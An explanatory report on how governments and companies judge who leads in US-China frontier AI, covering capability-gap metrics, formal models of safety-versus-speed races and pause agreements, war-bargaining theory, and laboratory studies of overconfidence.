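# How beliefs about who leads in frontier AI form, shape strategy and get revised

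## What it means to lead in frontier AI, and to believe that one does

A company or country leads in frontier AI when it has the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence at a given time. The main contenders are the companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in the United States, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI in China. Both countries' governments treat the contest as a matter of national power. The United States leads by the usual measures. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that American developers have built every model at the frontier since 2023 and that Chinese models have been seven months behind on average.

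Officials and executives infer who leads in frontier AI from test scores, chip counts and rumor, because nobody observes a lead directly. They act on that inference when they fund data centers, restrict exports, or keep or skip a round of safety tests. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) points out that governments and companies have little reason to disclose their progress or difficulties, so the true state of the competition seldom becomes clear until some event reveals it. People can therefore be wrong about who leads for a long time without noticing.

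### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models in existence at a given time. Models lose this status quickly because developers release new ones every few weeks or months.

Compute means the chips and processing time that developers use to train AI models and run them for users. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from a company that competes with the Chinese labs it describes, attributes most of the past gains in AI capability to using more compute. That is why analysts often count chips to judge who is ahead.

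An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its trained parameters, or weights, so anyone with the hardware can run and adapt it. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a US House of Representatives committee that most top American models are closed and reach customers through subscriptions or programming interfaces, while many Chinese companies publish their weights. In November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

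Distillation is training a model on the outputs of a stronger model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have documented large distillation campaigns against their models, and Anthropic attributes several to Chinese labs. Chan considers the campaigns serious but thinks distillation can improve a model only so far, and that Chinese labs have also made real innovations. Someone who attributes a rival's results to copying alone will expect the rival to stay behind for good.

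Export controls are legal limits on selling advanced chips, chip-making tools or related services to another country. The United States restricted sales of chips and tools to China in October 2022 and again in October 2023. Nvidia, the leading chip designer, made weaker chips that fell under the legal thresholds, and Epoch AI thinks smugglers probably brought in tens of thousands of stronger ones. Chan thinks the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up the growth of China's own chip industry in the longer run.

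### Ahead in what?

Leadership is easiest to judge by comparing the best released models, because outsiders can test them, but the result depends on the subject. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) reports that when Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it matched the best American models on some coding tests but trailed a seven-month-old American model in advanced mathematics.

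Comparisons of released models can miss a lab's best model. Anthropic announced its Mythos Preview model on April 7, 2026, and gave it only to selected partners, but its employees had had access to a version since February 24. Such comparisons left it out during those six weeks. Chinese labs' capabilities may also be hidden, since Anthropic observes that these labs seem to be moving away from open releases and keeping their best models proprietary.

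The United States has a large advantage in compute. Wang (2026), in *America and China*, puts US capacity at roughly seven times China's, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, found that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025. But chips need electricity, and Wang reports that China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, against about 200 in the United States. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China*, by Adamson, Khan and colleagues, argues that chips are America's main advantage and notes that China produces more doctorates in science and engineering.

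Ranking models by cost gives a different order again. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, a Tom's Hardware article on a September 2026 Mozilla report, describes the Chinese models as drastically cheaper to use. For routine work, a buyer may not care who leads at the frontier. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Qwen, Alibaba's open model family, which Airbnb's chief executive has praised as fast, capable and inexpensive.

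A country can also lead in use, meaning how far AI has spread through its economy and armed forces. Beijing's "AI+" plan aims for AI agents, applications and devices to reach 70% penetration of the economy by 2027, a target that Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes as vague and hard to quantify. DW reports that "good enough" Chinese models are already widely used in the country's businesses, government services and consumer devices. Abroad, *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026) describes African developers who choose a model for its affordability and the control it gives them. Who leads in use depends heavily on the measure. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, but American companies earn far more revenue from theirs.

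Military use is even harder to rank. Anthropic reports that the Chinese army is buying commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. This is evidence of adoption, but it gives little indication of which side's forces gain more from it.

An American official and a Chinese official could both be right to claim the lead if they are talking about different things. JPMorganChase's analysts also see the two countries as having different theories of how to win. In their view, the US is betting that frontier capability will bring an unassailable advantage, while China is betting that adoption, scale and integration into physical systems will matter more.

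### Two ways to count the months

People usually state a lead in AI models as a length of time. *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the "Months Behind" Myth in LLM Labs*, an observer's essay on Chinese labs, notes that "months behind" had long sounded like a vague boast or a warning, depending on one's position. The phrase has two quite different meanings.

The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader first reached the follower's current level. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. Suppose capability has a single score, the leader gains 15 points a year, the follower gains 10, and the leader is 5 points ahead today. The leader passed the follower's current score a third of a year ago, so the backward-looking gap is four months. The follower needs half a year to gain 5 points, so the forward-looking gap is six months. In general, the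 backward-looking gap is the difference in scores divided by the leader's annual gain, and the forward-looking gap is the same difference divided by the follower's annual gain. The two gaps are equal only when both sides improve at the same rate. The follower will still be behind when it reaches the leader's current level, because the leader will have improved in the meantime.

Real figures diverge in the same way. In July 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* placed Kimi K3 about five months behind the American frontier, looking backward. Looking forward, it projected from trend lines that Chinese models would reach the level of Mythos Preview in March 2027. The article calls this an eleven-month gap because it counts from the launch of Mythos Preview in April. The definition would suggest counting from Kimi K3's release instead, which gives a little under eight months.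 Readers who see these three figures in the press may take them for rival estimates, when all three can come from one analysis.

"Months behind" usually refers to the backward-looking gap, because the dates and scores already exist. The forward-looking gap is a forecast, and it needs assumptions about the follower's future compute, its talent and how much AI will speed up its research. Many decisions depend on this forecast. For example, a bank that wants to repair its software before a rival state can attack it with a model like Mythos needs to know how long it has. Rhodium Group's claim that China will field such a capability "within months" is forward-looking, so an average of past gaps supports it only if the past pace continues.

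The same lead in months can also mean a larger or smaller gap in capability, depending on how fast AI is improving. According to the same article, the length of software task that AI models can complete has been doubling roughly every four months. At that pace, a seven-month lead means handling tasks about 3.4 times as long (2 to the power 7/4). If the doubling time fell to two months, the same lead would mean handling tasks about eleven times as long.

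### The parts of a belief about a lead

A belief about a lead consists of an estimate of the gap, a degree of confidence in that estimate, an expected direction of change, and an assumption about what the lead is worth.

*Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), by the threat intelligence company Recorded Future, gives an estimate of the gap, a level of confidence and an expected direction. It says that Chinese models were "likely" three to six months behind at the time, and that China was unlikely to overtake the United States in a sustained way by 2030. Most public statements don't distinguish between these three elements, or give only the number.

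Informed people disagree about whether the American lead is growing or shrinking. The Council on Foreign Relations compared the published plans of Nvidia and China's Huawei and projected that the best American AI chips would go from about five times as powerful as Huawei's best to seventeen times by 2027. JPMorganChase's analysts, who look at energy, finance and adoption as well as hardware, find the American lead narrower and more fragile than is commonly believed, and think China is gaining in the areas where gains are hardest to reverse. These findings can both be right, because a widening gap in chips need not widen the gap in models or in their use. Wang says he used to think China was better placed in the long run, provided it could solve its compute shortage. Over the past year he moved toward the American side, mainly because the compute gap kept growing.

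The assumption about how much a lead is worth gets the least attention and probably matters most. At one extreme, the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* reports testimony by Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the Silverado Policy Accelerator, that whoever fields the best models on the best infrastructure will likely win the 21st century. Anthropic takes a milder view, rejecting the image of a race with a finish line but still thinking that a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 would be "enormously advantageous". Rhodium Group calls it hubris for Washington to believe that America can "lock in" its advantage.

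*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sullivan and Feldman, 2026), co-written by Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, tries to make such assumptions explicit. It asks whether AI will progress to superintelligence, meaning systems that far outpace humans and can improve themselves, or level off for a long time; whether rivals will find breakthroughs hard or easy to copy; and whether China is racing for the frontier or preparing to imitate. Two answers to each question give eight possible worlds. If superintelligence is within reach and catching up is hard, a narrow lead could prove decisive. If progress levels off and copying is easy, the same lead soon disappears, and the advantage goes to whoever spreads the technology fastest. Two officials who agree that the gap is seven months, and on how sure they are, could therefore still want opposite policies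 because they expect different worlds.

### What depends on the belief

Spending is the clearest example of a decision that depends on how much a lead matters. The Carnegie Endowment expects America's biggest technology companies to spend some $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026. If a lead could be decisive and China is racing, Sullivan and Feldman think Washington might have to consider a mobilization like the Manhattan Project. If progress levels off, they see a better case for spending on adoption.

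Their advice on secrecy also depends on how easily breakthroughs can be copied. If copying is hard, model weights and data centers are worth guarding against theft. If copying is easy and proliferation inevitable, secrecy achieves little, and America may do better to publish or widely license safe versions of its systems. The case for export controls depends not only on how easy copying is but also on why. Chip controls would be essentially useless if China's chip industry could replace American supplies, but they could still delay China if copying is easy because of distillation or theft.

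Sullivan and Feldman argue that with no rival near, the United States could more comfortably hold back development until safety work catches up. Anthropic argues that in a close race, companies would feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. These arguments are plausible, but they show only that a large lead makes caution easier, not that leaders who believe they are far ahead will be cautious. Such leaders might just as easily use their lead to press on.

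The sources disagree about negotiation more than they seem to. Anthropic believes that talks with China on AI safety go best when the United States holds a large advantage, and *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends extending the lead to gain time for managing risks and leverage in international talks. Sullivan and Feldman see another route to a deal if superintelligence is easy to copy. Both governments would then have reason to fear that terrorists or rogue states will get it, and that shared danger could make an agreement on restraint more viable. On that view, a small lead does not rule out talks. Anthropic's position also suits its business, since tighter controls would hold back its Chinese competitors, though that does not make the argument wrong.

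### Complacency and false alarm

Beliefs about who leads can be wrong in two opposite ways. Complacency is believing that one leads when one does not, or that one's lead is larger or safer than it is. False alarm is fearing a rival's lead that does not exist.

JPMorganChase gives an example of complacency. The assumption that China can imitate but not innovate, common in some American circles, gave some policymakers and companies "a false sense of security". CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* warns against celebrating early victories in a contest that may have barely begun. RAND's *AI and Geopolitics* imagines a scenario in which policymakers in the advanced democracies play down Chinese progress until three Chinese organizations announce a breakthrough that stuns them. The standard example of false alarm is the reaction to DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025, which some commentators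 likened to the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957. Roberts (2025), in *What Would a 'Sputnik Moment' for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, found few meaningful parallels and little sign that China was outcompeting the United States in advanced AI.

One event can expose the first error and set off the second. The gap was narrower than many Americans had thought, but the United States was still ahead. A government can also make both errors at once, by panicking about a rival's newest model while ignoring how widely the rival's factories use older ones. Roberts considers this a likely way for America to really fall behind, because Chinese gains from practical use would compound slowly and no single launch would show Washington that it had chosen the wrong path.

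Judging how common either error is, and what it leads people to do, requires several kinds of evidence. Formal models show what a rational actor would do given a certain belief about the gap, but not whether anyone holds that belief or reasons that well. Experiments can compare where people think they rank with where they actually rank, though in tasks far smaller than building an AI model. Archives of past technology races contain both what leaders believed at the time and what later proved true, a comparison no one can yet make for AI. Measurements of American and Chinese models are the closest available approximation of the true gap, so present beliefs can be checked against them. Leaders' public statements reveal which assumptions they rely on, but people who want money or tighter controls have reason to slant what they say. The releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3 make it possible to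 compare opinions before and after a shock. Company histories add many more cases of rivals misjudging one another, in markets where the losses eventually appeared in the accounts.

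## Formal models of what actors do when they are unsure who is ahead

Theorists build a formal model of a technology race by specifying what each competitor wants, can do and knows, then working out what a rational competitor would choose. Such a model can isolate the effect of a belief, although it can't show who leads in AI. For example, a theorist can let two rivals see each other's progress, then hide it from them while keeping everything else the same, which nobody can do with real governments or companies.

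### A race in which knowledge is dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a ceiling µ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The probability that the winner's AI works equals the winner's safety level. If it doesn't work, it causes a disaster for everyone.

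A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0. A rival's working AI is worth 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team gains by changing its own choice alone. They consider three cases: teams know nobody's capability, not even their own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows everyone's. With two teams, full enmity and a ceiling of 2, their formulas give a disaster risk of zero when teams know no capabilities, 33% when each knows only its own, and 42% when all capabilities are public.

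Ignorance is safe here because a team can't tell whether cutting corners would help. If it lowers its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by half that amount. But it also takes the extra risk in the half of cases it would have won anyway, so it gains nothing. A team that learns it is weak has more reason to take risks, and in this example it sets its safety at half its capability. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends on its lead. A leader 0.2 ahead sets its safety at only 0.2, because at any higher level its rival could profitably undercut it on safety.

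In this example, the race is more dangerous when information is public than when it is private. If teams know only their own capability, the winner has cut corners only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. If every team's capability is public, the race is dangerous whenever the top two teams are close in capability, even if both are strong.

The result has exceptions. With enmity at 0.5 and a ceiling of 0.5, the risk is 50% with no information, 78% with private information and 67% with public information, so rivals that already have private information reduce the risk by disclosing it. Extra teams usually increase the risk, but they reduce it when teams know only their own capability and the ceiling is high, because a weak team is then less likely to win.

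Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to the position of a team that does not know its own capability. The researchers knew what resources they had, but not how hard AI would be to build or which route would lead to it.

### Adding luck

In that model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep the trade-off between speed and safety but let luck play a part. Two states compete to build a powerful and dangerous technology. State i has capability x_i and chooses safety s_i, and its performance is k_i = x_i − s_i. Its chance of winning is

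P(i wins) = e^(m·k_i) / (e^(m·k_i) + e^(m·k_j))

where m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. As m grows, a small advantage in performance counts for more, and in the limit the better performer always wins, which brings back the model of Armstrong and colleagues. Only the difference in performance enters the formula, so two strong states and two weak ones face the same odds if the gap is the same.

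State i's expected payoff is

s_i · P(i wins) + (1 − η) · s_j · P(j wins)

where η is enmity. A state benefits from its own safety only if it wins, and it cares about its rival's safety only as far as it can live with its rival's victory.

Emery-Xu and colleagues solve the model for the same three information conditions. They regard private information as the most realistic, since governments guard their secrets, and treat the case in which states don't know even their own capability as a lower bound on what a state could know. Public information describes a world in which states demonstrate their capabilities or spies discover them.

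More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting safety raises the chance of winning by more. Suppose two states both know they are exactly level. If one cuts its safety s by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by m/4 times that amount, where m is the decisiveness of the race. Winning instead of losing is worth s·η, where η is enmity, but the cut also adds risk in the half of cases in which the state would have won anyway. Each state chooses s = 2/(mη), where the gain and the added risk balance, or full safety if that number is above 1. With enmity at 0.9, level rivals set safety at 1 when m is 2, at 0.44 when m is 5, and at 0.11 when m is 20.

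Disclosure can make a race safer or more dangerous. If the two states discover that they are far apart, the laggard has little reason to gamble and the leader has room to be careful. If they discover that they are close, each sees that slightly less safety could win the race, so both cut safety. Which effect is stronger depends on decisiveness (m). With a ceiling of 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is safer than private information when m is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6.

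The crossover arises because risk responds to decisiveness (m) at different rates under public and private information. Under public information, most of the danger comes from close races, where the temptation to cut corners rises and falls directly with m. As m falls and luck matters more, close rivals quickly restore their safety. Under private information, much of the danger comes from weak states that gamble without knowing how close their rival is, and these states change their behavior more slowly.

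At these values, however, nearly all the added risk comes from states learning their own strength rather than their rival's. In the limit where the better performer always wins, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a disaster risk of 20% when states know nothing, and about 49% whether each state knows only its own strength or its rival's as well. Governments cannot choose to be ignorant of their own strength, so their practical choice is how much to reveal to a rival, and the best choice depends on the model's parameters.

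### What a wrong belief costs

Suppose a state has capability 0.9, both sides choose the same level of safety, and m is 5. If the state believes its rival's capability is 0.3, it expects to win with probability 0.95. If the rival's capability is actually 0.7, the true probability is 0.73. When m is 20, these probabilities are 0.99999 and 0.98, so the same misjudgment seems to matter little.

It does matter, because rivals choose different levels of safety. The table gives the model's equilibrium for both gaps when capabilities are public and enmity is 0.9.

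| Decisiveness (m) | Gap in capability | Leader's chance at equal safety | Leader's safety in equilibrium | Approximate risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 35% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 53% |
| 20 | 0.6 | 0.99999 | 0.60 | 45% |
| 20 | 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.23 | 80% |

A leader with a large lead gives up much of it to improve safety. At m = 5 and a gap of 0.6, this lowers its chance of winning from 0.95 to 0.72. The leader accepts the lower chance because winning is worth nothing if it ends in disaster.

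The model does not include mistaken beliefs, but its formulas can be used to calculate their effects. A complacent leader might put its rival at 0.3 when the rival is at 0.7 and knows the true gap. The leader then chooses the safety level that suits a large lead, while the rival cuts corners as it would in a close race. At m = 5, the leader's chance of winning is 0.30, compared with 0.59 if it had known the true gap. At m = 20, the chance is 0.002 instead of 0.77, and the risk of disaster rises from about 80% to 91% because the state that took fewer precautions almost always wins.

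In the opposite error, the rival is at 0.3 but the leader fears that it is at 0.7, much as Allied scientists feared a German bomb. The leader still wins more often than not, but it gives up safety needlessly. The risk of disaster rises from 35% to about 50% at m = 5, and from 45% to 77% at m = 20. In this model, then, complacency mainly lowers the leader's chance of winning, while false alarm mainly raises the risk of disaster for everyone. Both errors do more harm when the race is decisive.

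Emery-Xu and colleagues match each combination of information and gap to a historical case. For instance, the space race represents close rivals competing in the open, and the missile race of the 1950s represents a large supposed gap under secrecy. Because they chose the cases themselves and used only one per combination, the cases illustrate the argument but do not test it. They also show that states take less care when the loser's tests can cause a disaster too, because each state then benefits less from its own caution.

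A bigger lead is not always safer. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model when states deploy a technology before they have learned how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is weak, the laggard holds back unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is close behind, it deploys despite the danger, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. Keeping a hostile rival slightly behind may therefore not make the world safer.

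### Stopping when the rival might not notice

In the models of Armstrong et al. and Emery-Xu et al., each side makes one choice and cannot change it. Real companies can watch each other and stop. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both favored a pause if every competitor paused too. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examine why two firms might fail to stop even when both want to.

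Two firms advance their technology at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. As long as the more advanced firm keeps going, a disaster could end both firms' profits forever. Once both have stopped, the risk disappears and they keep earning from the technology they have built.

Fudenberg and Koh's benchmark for the race is an imaginary firm that, at every moment, mistakenly assumes its rival's technology will stay at its current level. The firm overestimates the profit from continuing because it expects a growing lead, when its rival is advancing just as fast. It stops only when the percentage gain in profit from a little more progress falls to the rate of disaster risk.

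The real firms in the model do not make this mistake. If each sees at once when the other stops, they never go further than the mistaken firm would. At that point, continuing alone risks more than it gains, so each firm knows that if it stops, its rival will see this and prefer to stop too. Neither has a reason to continue. They go at least as far as a monopolist would, so competition carries the technology to somewhere between the monopolist's stopping point and the mistaken firm's.

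One of their examples divides the market by the same formula that Emery-Xu and colleagues use for the chance of winning, with γ in place of m. A higher γ means that a lead brings more customers, and both firms then accept more danger. When γ is zero, the firms share the market equally whoever is ahead, and with the example's other values they stop after about 1.0 unit of time. When γ is 1, the stopping point lies between 1.9 and 3.5.

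The result changes if a firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. The firm that stops first falls behind while its rival races on, and the danger continues. If the average delay is long enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, in which disaster is certain, although other equilibria in which both firms stop may survive. If detection is fast, the firms race past the earlier limit only by an amount roughly proportional to the delay.

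But the delay in noticing a stop may have to be very long for racing forever to be an equilibrium. In one example, disaster arrives on average after one unit of time spent racing, and the delay must exceed fifteen units. Two firms in that situation could stop even with poor monitoring if they trusted each other to be rational.

Distrust does more damage, as Fudenberg and Koh show by letting each firm suspect that its rival is a type that will never stop, whatever happens. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even if both firms are rational. At intermediate trust, the firms may both stop or keep racing until disaster strikes, depending on what each expects. At high trust, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever, and the likelihood falls further as trust rises. In the same example, with an average delay of two units, trust is low when each firm gives its rival less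 than about a 9% chance of being rational, and high when that chance is above about 17%. Those thresholds are low because the example makes disaster imminent and lets firms that stop collect profits forever, so they don't show how much trust real AI companies would need.

Better monitoring can at first make matters worse. A firm that doubts its rival can keep racing until it sees the rival stop, and faster detection reduces what it loses by waiting. If each firm gives the other about an 8% chance of being rational, waiting becomes so attractive once the average detection delay falls below 2.3 units that the firms can no longer agree to stop together. A firm gains by stopping first only when the delay falls below about 0.56. A slow inspection system could therefore undo an agreement that had worked without one.

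The ceiling on the race also depends on the assumption that a firm that stops cannot resume. Fudenberg and Koh note that if it can, its threat to resume can push the race past the ceiling or keep both firms well below it.

### Hidden models and public warnings

AI companies usually have better models internally than the ones they have released. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study how this affects an agreement to go slowly. In their model, firms can speed up, pause and restart, while safety research advances at a fixed pace slower than the firms' top speed. The agreement requires firms to keep capability level with safety. If new models become visible only after a lag, a firm can break the agreement and race undetected until the lag ends. If safety research moves at half of top speed, a six-week lag, like the one before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview,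 would let a cheating firm gain a lead equal to three weeks of full-speed work.

At intermediate levels of risk, firms can sustain pacing only if the lag is short enough. At low risk they race however short the lag is, and at high risk they can sustain pacing however long it is. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside the companies, such as the research organization METR, could make cheating less attractive by revealing internal progress early. This differs from the advice for a highly decisive race, where firms can only choose how many corners to cut, and knowing that a rival is close tempts them to cut more. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can punish a cheat by racing, so making progress visible discourages cheating.

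Companies also reveal their progress without meaning to. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) models a lab that finds a dangerous capability and can publish a verified warning. Defenders can then fix the weakness, but a competitor may infer that the lab is ahead and speed up. Advanced labs have more to lose from that, so they publish less often. In a numerical example, 18% of advanced labs that find a danger publish it, compared with 28% of other labs, and the rival speeds up after 61% of warnings. Adding a confidential channel to defenders alongside the public one cuts the 61% to 8%.

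Subsidizing warnings produces more of them but also makes the rival more likely to speed up after each one. Ding shows that without a subsidy, voluntary warnings still reduce accidents on balance, because a lab that shares the risk would accept the drawbacks of publishing only if warnings reduced that risk. Evidence from real companies is thin. Ding finds that the public record does not establish whether Anthropic's Mythos announcement changed OpenAI's schedule, though OpenAI says it started work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere.

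### From racing to war

A mistaken belief about who is stronger can also lead to war. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in *The Causes of War* (1973) that wars usually begin when two countries disagree about their relative strength. Political scientists call this mutual optimism, meaning that each side thinks it would probably win.

James Fearon set out the logic in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War is costly, so two states that agreed on the likely outcome could both do better by dividing the stakes without fighting. Suppose they agree that each has an even chance of winning, and a war would cost each side a tenth of the stakes. Either would accept any share above 40%, so many divisions would satisfy both. If each instead puts its own chance at 70%, each will insist on at least 60%, and no division can satisfy both.

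The two sides could settle their disagreement by comparing evidence, but neither has much reason to be honest. A state that exaggerates its strength may get a better deal, so its rival discounts all its claims and may disregard even true ones.

AI could make such disagreements more likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that officials can count planes and missiles but not AI, and that measurements of AI capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments may therefore reach different conclusions about how AI has changed the balance of power. One may also enter a confrontation without knowing that the other has already broken into its computers.

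A state may also attack because it expects to be weaker later. In Fearon's account, such preventive wars happen because a rising state can't credibly promise to be generous once it is strong. Such a war can break out even when both sides know exactly how strong each of them is.

Debs and Monteiro, in *Known Unknowns* (2014), object that many shifts in power result from a choice, such as a decision to build nuclear weapons. Suppose a rival could see that decision as soon as a state made it. If the weapons would harm the rival more than a war would, the rival would attack, and the state, expecting this, would not build them. If the weapons would harm the rival less than a war would, the rival would tolerate them, so neither case leads to war.

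Preventive war over a chosen shift in power therefore requires uncertainty about the choice. A state may gamble that it can arm in secret, and a rival that fears this may attack a state that is not arming. Debs and Monteiro explain the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 this way. In a related model by Bas and Coe (2016), which Emery-Xu and colleagues discuss, an estimate of how soon a rival will finish arming predicts preventive war better than the fact that it is arming. In the terms used for AI, this estimate is a belief about the forward-looking gap.

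The best-known proposal to apply this logic to AI is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI. They want states to deter any bid for dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage it with cyberattacks or, in extreme cases, strikes on data centers. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

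Rendall and colleagues doubt that such threats would work. They think cyberattacks might not stop a rival's program, and they find it hard to imagine the United States or China starting a war with a nuclear power over something that looks harmless, citing Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025). The one exception they allow is that a government might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself at great speed.

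Both that exception and the proposal itself depend on what each government can see. A threat of sabotage deters only if the threatening state can recognize a bid for dominance in time and distinguish it from ordinary research. Otherwise, the state may miss a real bid or attack a project that isn't one.

Rendall and colleagues observe that officials who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction may neglect its dangers, but are also less likely to start a war to prevent it.

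### What the models take for granted

All these results depend on the theorists' assumptions. Emery-Xu and colleagues fix each state's capability in advance and assume that both states know how decisive the race is. Fudenberg and Koh likewise assume that firms know how the risk of disaster grows as they advance. In reality, nobody knows how decisive the AI race is, and informed people disagree widely about what a lead is worth. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest an extension in which a state that doesn't consider the race decisive cuts corners because it thinks its rival does. Two governments could then race even if neither considered the race decisive.

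All of these models also treat a state or a company as a single actor with one set of beliefs. In practice, an intelligence agency, a finance ministry and a president can hold different views of a rival, and a chief executive may hear only the assessment most flattering to the company.

The most consequential assumption is that everyone updates rationally. A state that does not know its rival's capability still knows the range of possibilities and how likely each one is. With capability 0.9, a ceiling of 1.44, m = 5 and equal safety, it would estimate its chance of winning at about 0.62. It cannot raise that estimate to 0.95 by deciding, without evidence, that its rival is at 0.3. It can be unlucky in a single race, but its expectations are correct on average over many races.

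Rational states would not stay mutually optimistic for long either. Fearon noted that two rational leaders with the same information should reach the same estimate, so a lasting disagreement requires private information. He also noted that each side should learn something from the other's willingness to fight. Governments that dismiss unwelcome evidence, or start out overrating themselves, could disagree for years even when they have all the facts.

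The models therefore show how much harm a wrong belief about a rival could do, but not how often people hold one or whether they correct it when evidence arrives. Those are questions about human judgment, which psychologists and economists have tested in the laboratory.

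## Experiments on overconfidence and on being ahead or behind

In the race models, a competitor that can't see its rival still estimates the rival's strength correctly on average. Psychologists and economists can test this in the laboratory, where they know everyone's true score and can compare it with what each person believes. Their evidence comes from quizzes, market games, wargames and surveys of officials, all far simpler than building a frontier model.

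### Three kinds of overconfidence

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) separated three errors that researchers had long called "overconfidence". Overestimation is thinking one's performance is better than it is. Overplacement is thinking one ranks higher against others than one does. Overprecision is being surer of an estimate than the evidence allows.

Suppose a lab's best model can complete 60% of a set of software tasks and a rival's can complete 55%. If the lab believes the figures are 75% and 70%, it overestimates its own model but gets its lead right. If it believes they are 60% and 40%, it judges its own model correctly but overplaces itself by 15 points. If it is 90% sure that its lead is between four and six points, when its tests could easily be off by ten, it is overprecise, even though its estimate is correct.

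Complacency about a lead is overplacement, and false alarm is the opposite error, underplacement. Overprecision can accompany either error, and it is also harmful in itself, because a government that feels sure of its estimate has little reason to look for new evidence or prepare for a surprise.

Overestimation, overplacement and overprecision each take different evidence to detect. A lab can test its model harder to find out whether it overestimates the model, but it needs to know what its rivals have to find out whether it overplaces itself. Overprecision rarely shows in a single claim. Recorded Future, for example, wrote that Chinese models were "likely" three to six months behind. That estimate could have been right or wrong by luck, so only a long record of such statements would show whether its "likely" is too strong.

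### Why fast progress can feel like a lead

Moore and Healy measured all three errors in one experiment. They had 82 students at Carnegie Mellon University take 18 ten-question quizzes, six easy, six medium and six hard. Participants could earn up to $25 for ranking high and up to $2 for each accurate prediction. They gave a probability for each score from 0 to 10, both for themselves and for a randomly chosen earlier participant. The table shows what they believed after taking each quiz but before seeing the answers.

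| Quiz | Average score | Average estimate of own score | Overestimation | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | 0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | 0.79 | −1.36 |

On easy quizzes, people slightly underestimated their own scores but overestimated how well they did compared with others. The pattern reversed on hard quizzes, where they overestimated their scores and underestimated how they compared. So if someone overestimates their own work, that isn't evidence that they overrate their rank.

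Moore and Healy explain this by what people know. Everyone has imperfect information about their own performance and worse information about everyone else's. Someone who expected to score 5 and scored 9 can't tell whether the quiz was easy or she did unusually well, so she assumes a little of both. Her best guess of another person's score is

β · m + (1 − β) · x

where m is the score she expected beforehand and x is the score she got. The weight β is v_L / (v_S + v_L), where v_S measures how much quizzes vary in difficulty and v_L how much people vary in skill and luck. If the two vary equally, β is one half, and she puts the other person at 7. If the quiz was easy for everyone and the other person also scored 9, she has overplaced herself by two points. Had she scored 1 on a hard quiz, she would have put the other person at 3 and thought herself behind.

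This explanation doesn't require people to be vain. Before the quizzes, participants expected the same average score, 5.36, for themselves and for others. The formula follows from Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, so even the perfectly rational competitors in the race models would make this mistake. Their errors would cancel out over a mix of easy and hard tasks, but on any one task they would tend to err in the same direction. Participants saw their own score and the other person's after every quiz, yet they misjudged their relative performance about as badly at the end as at the start.

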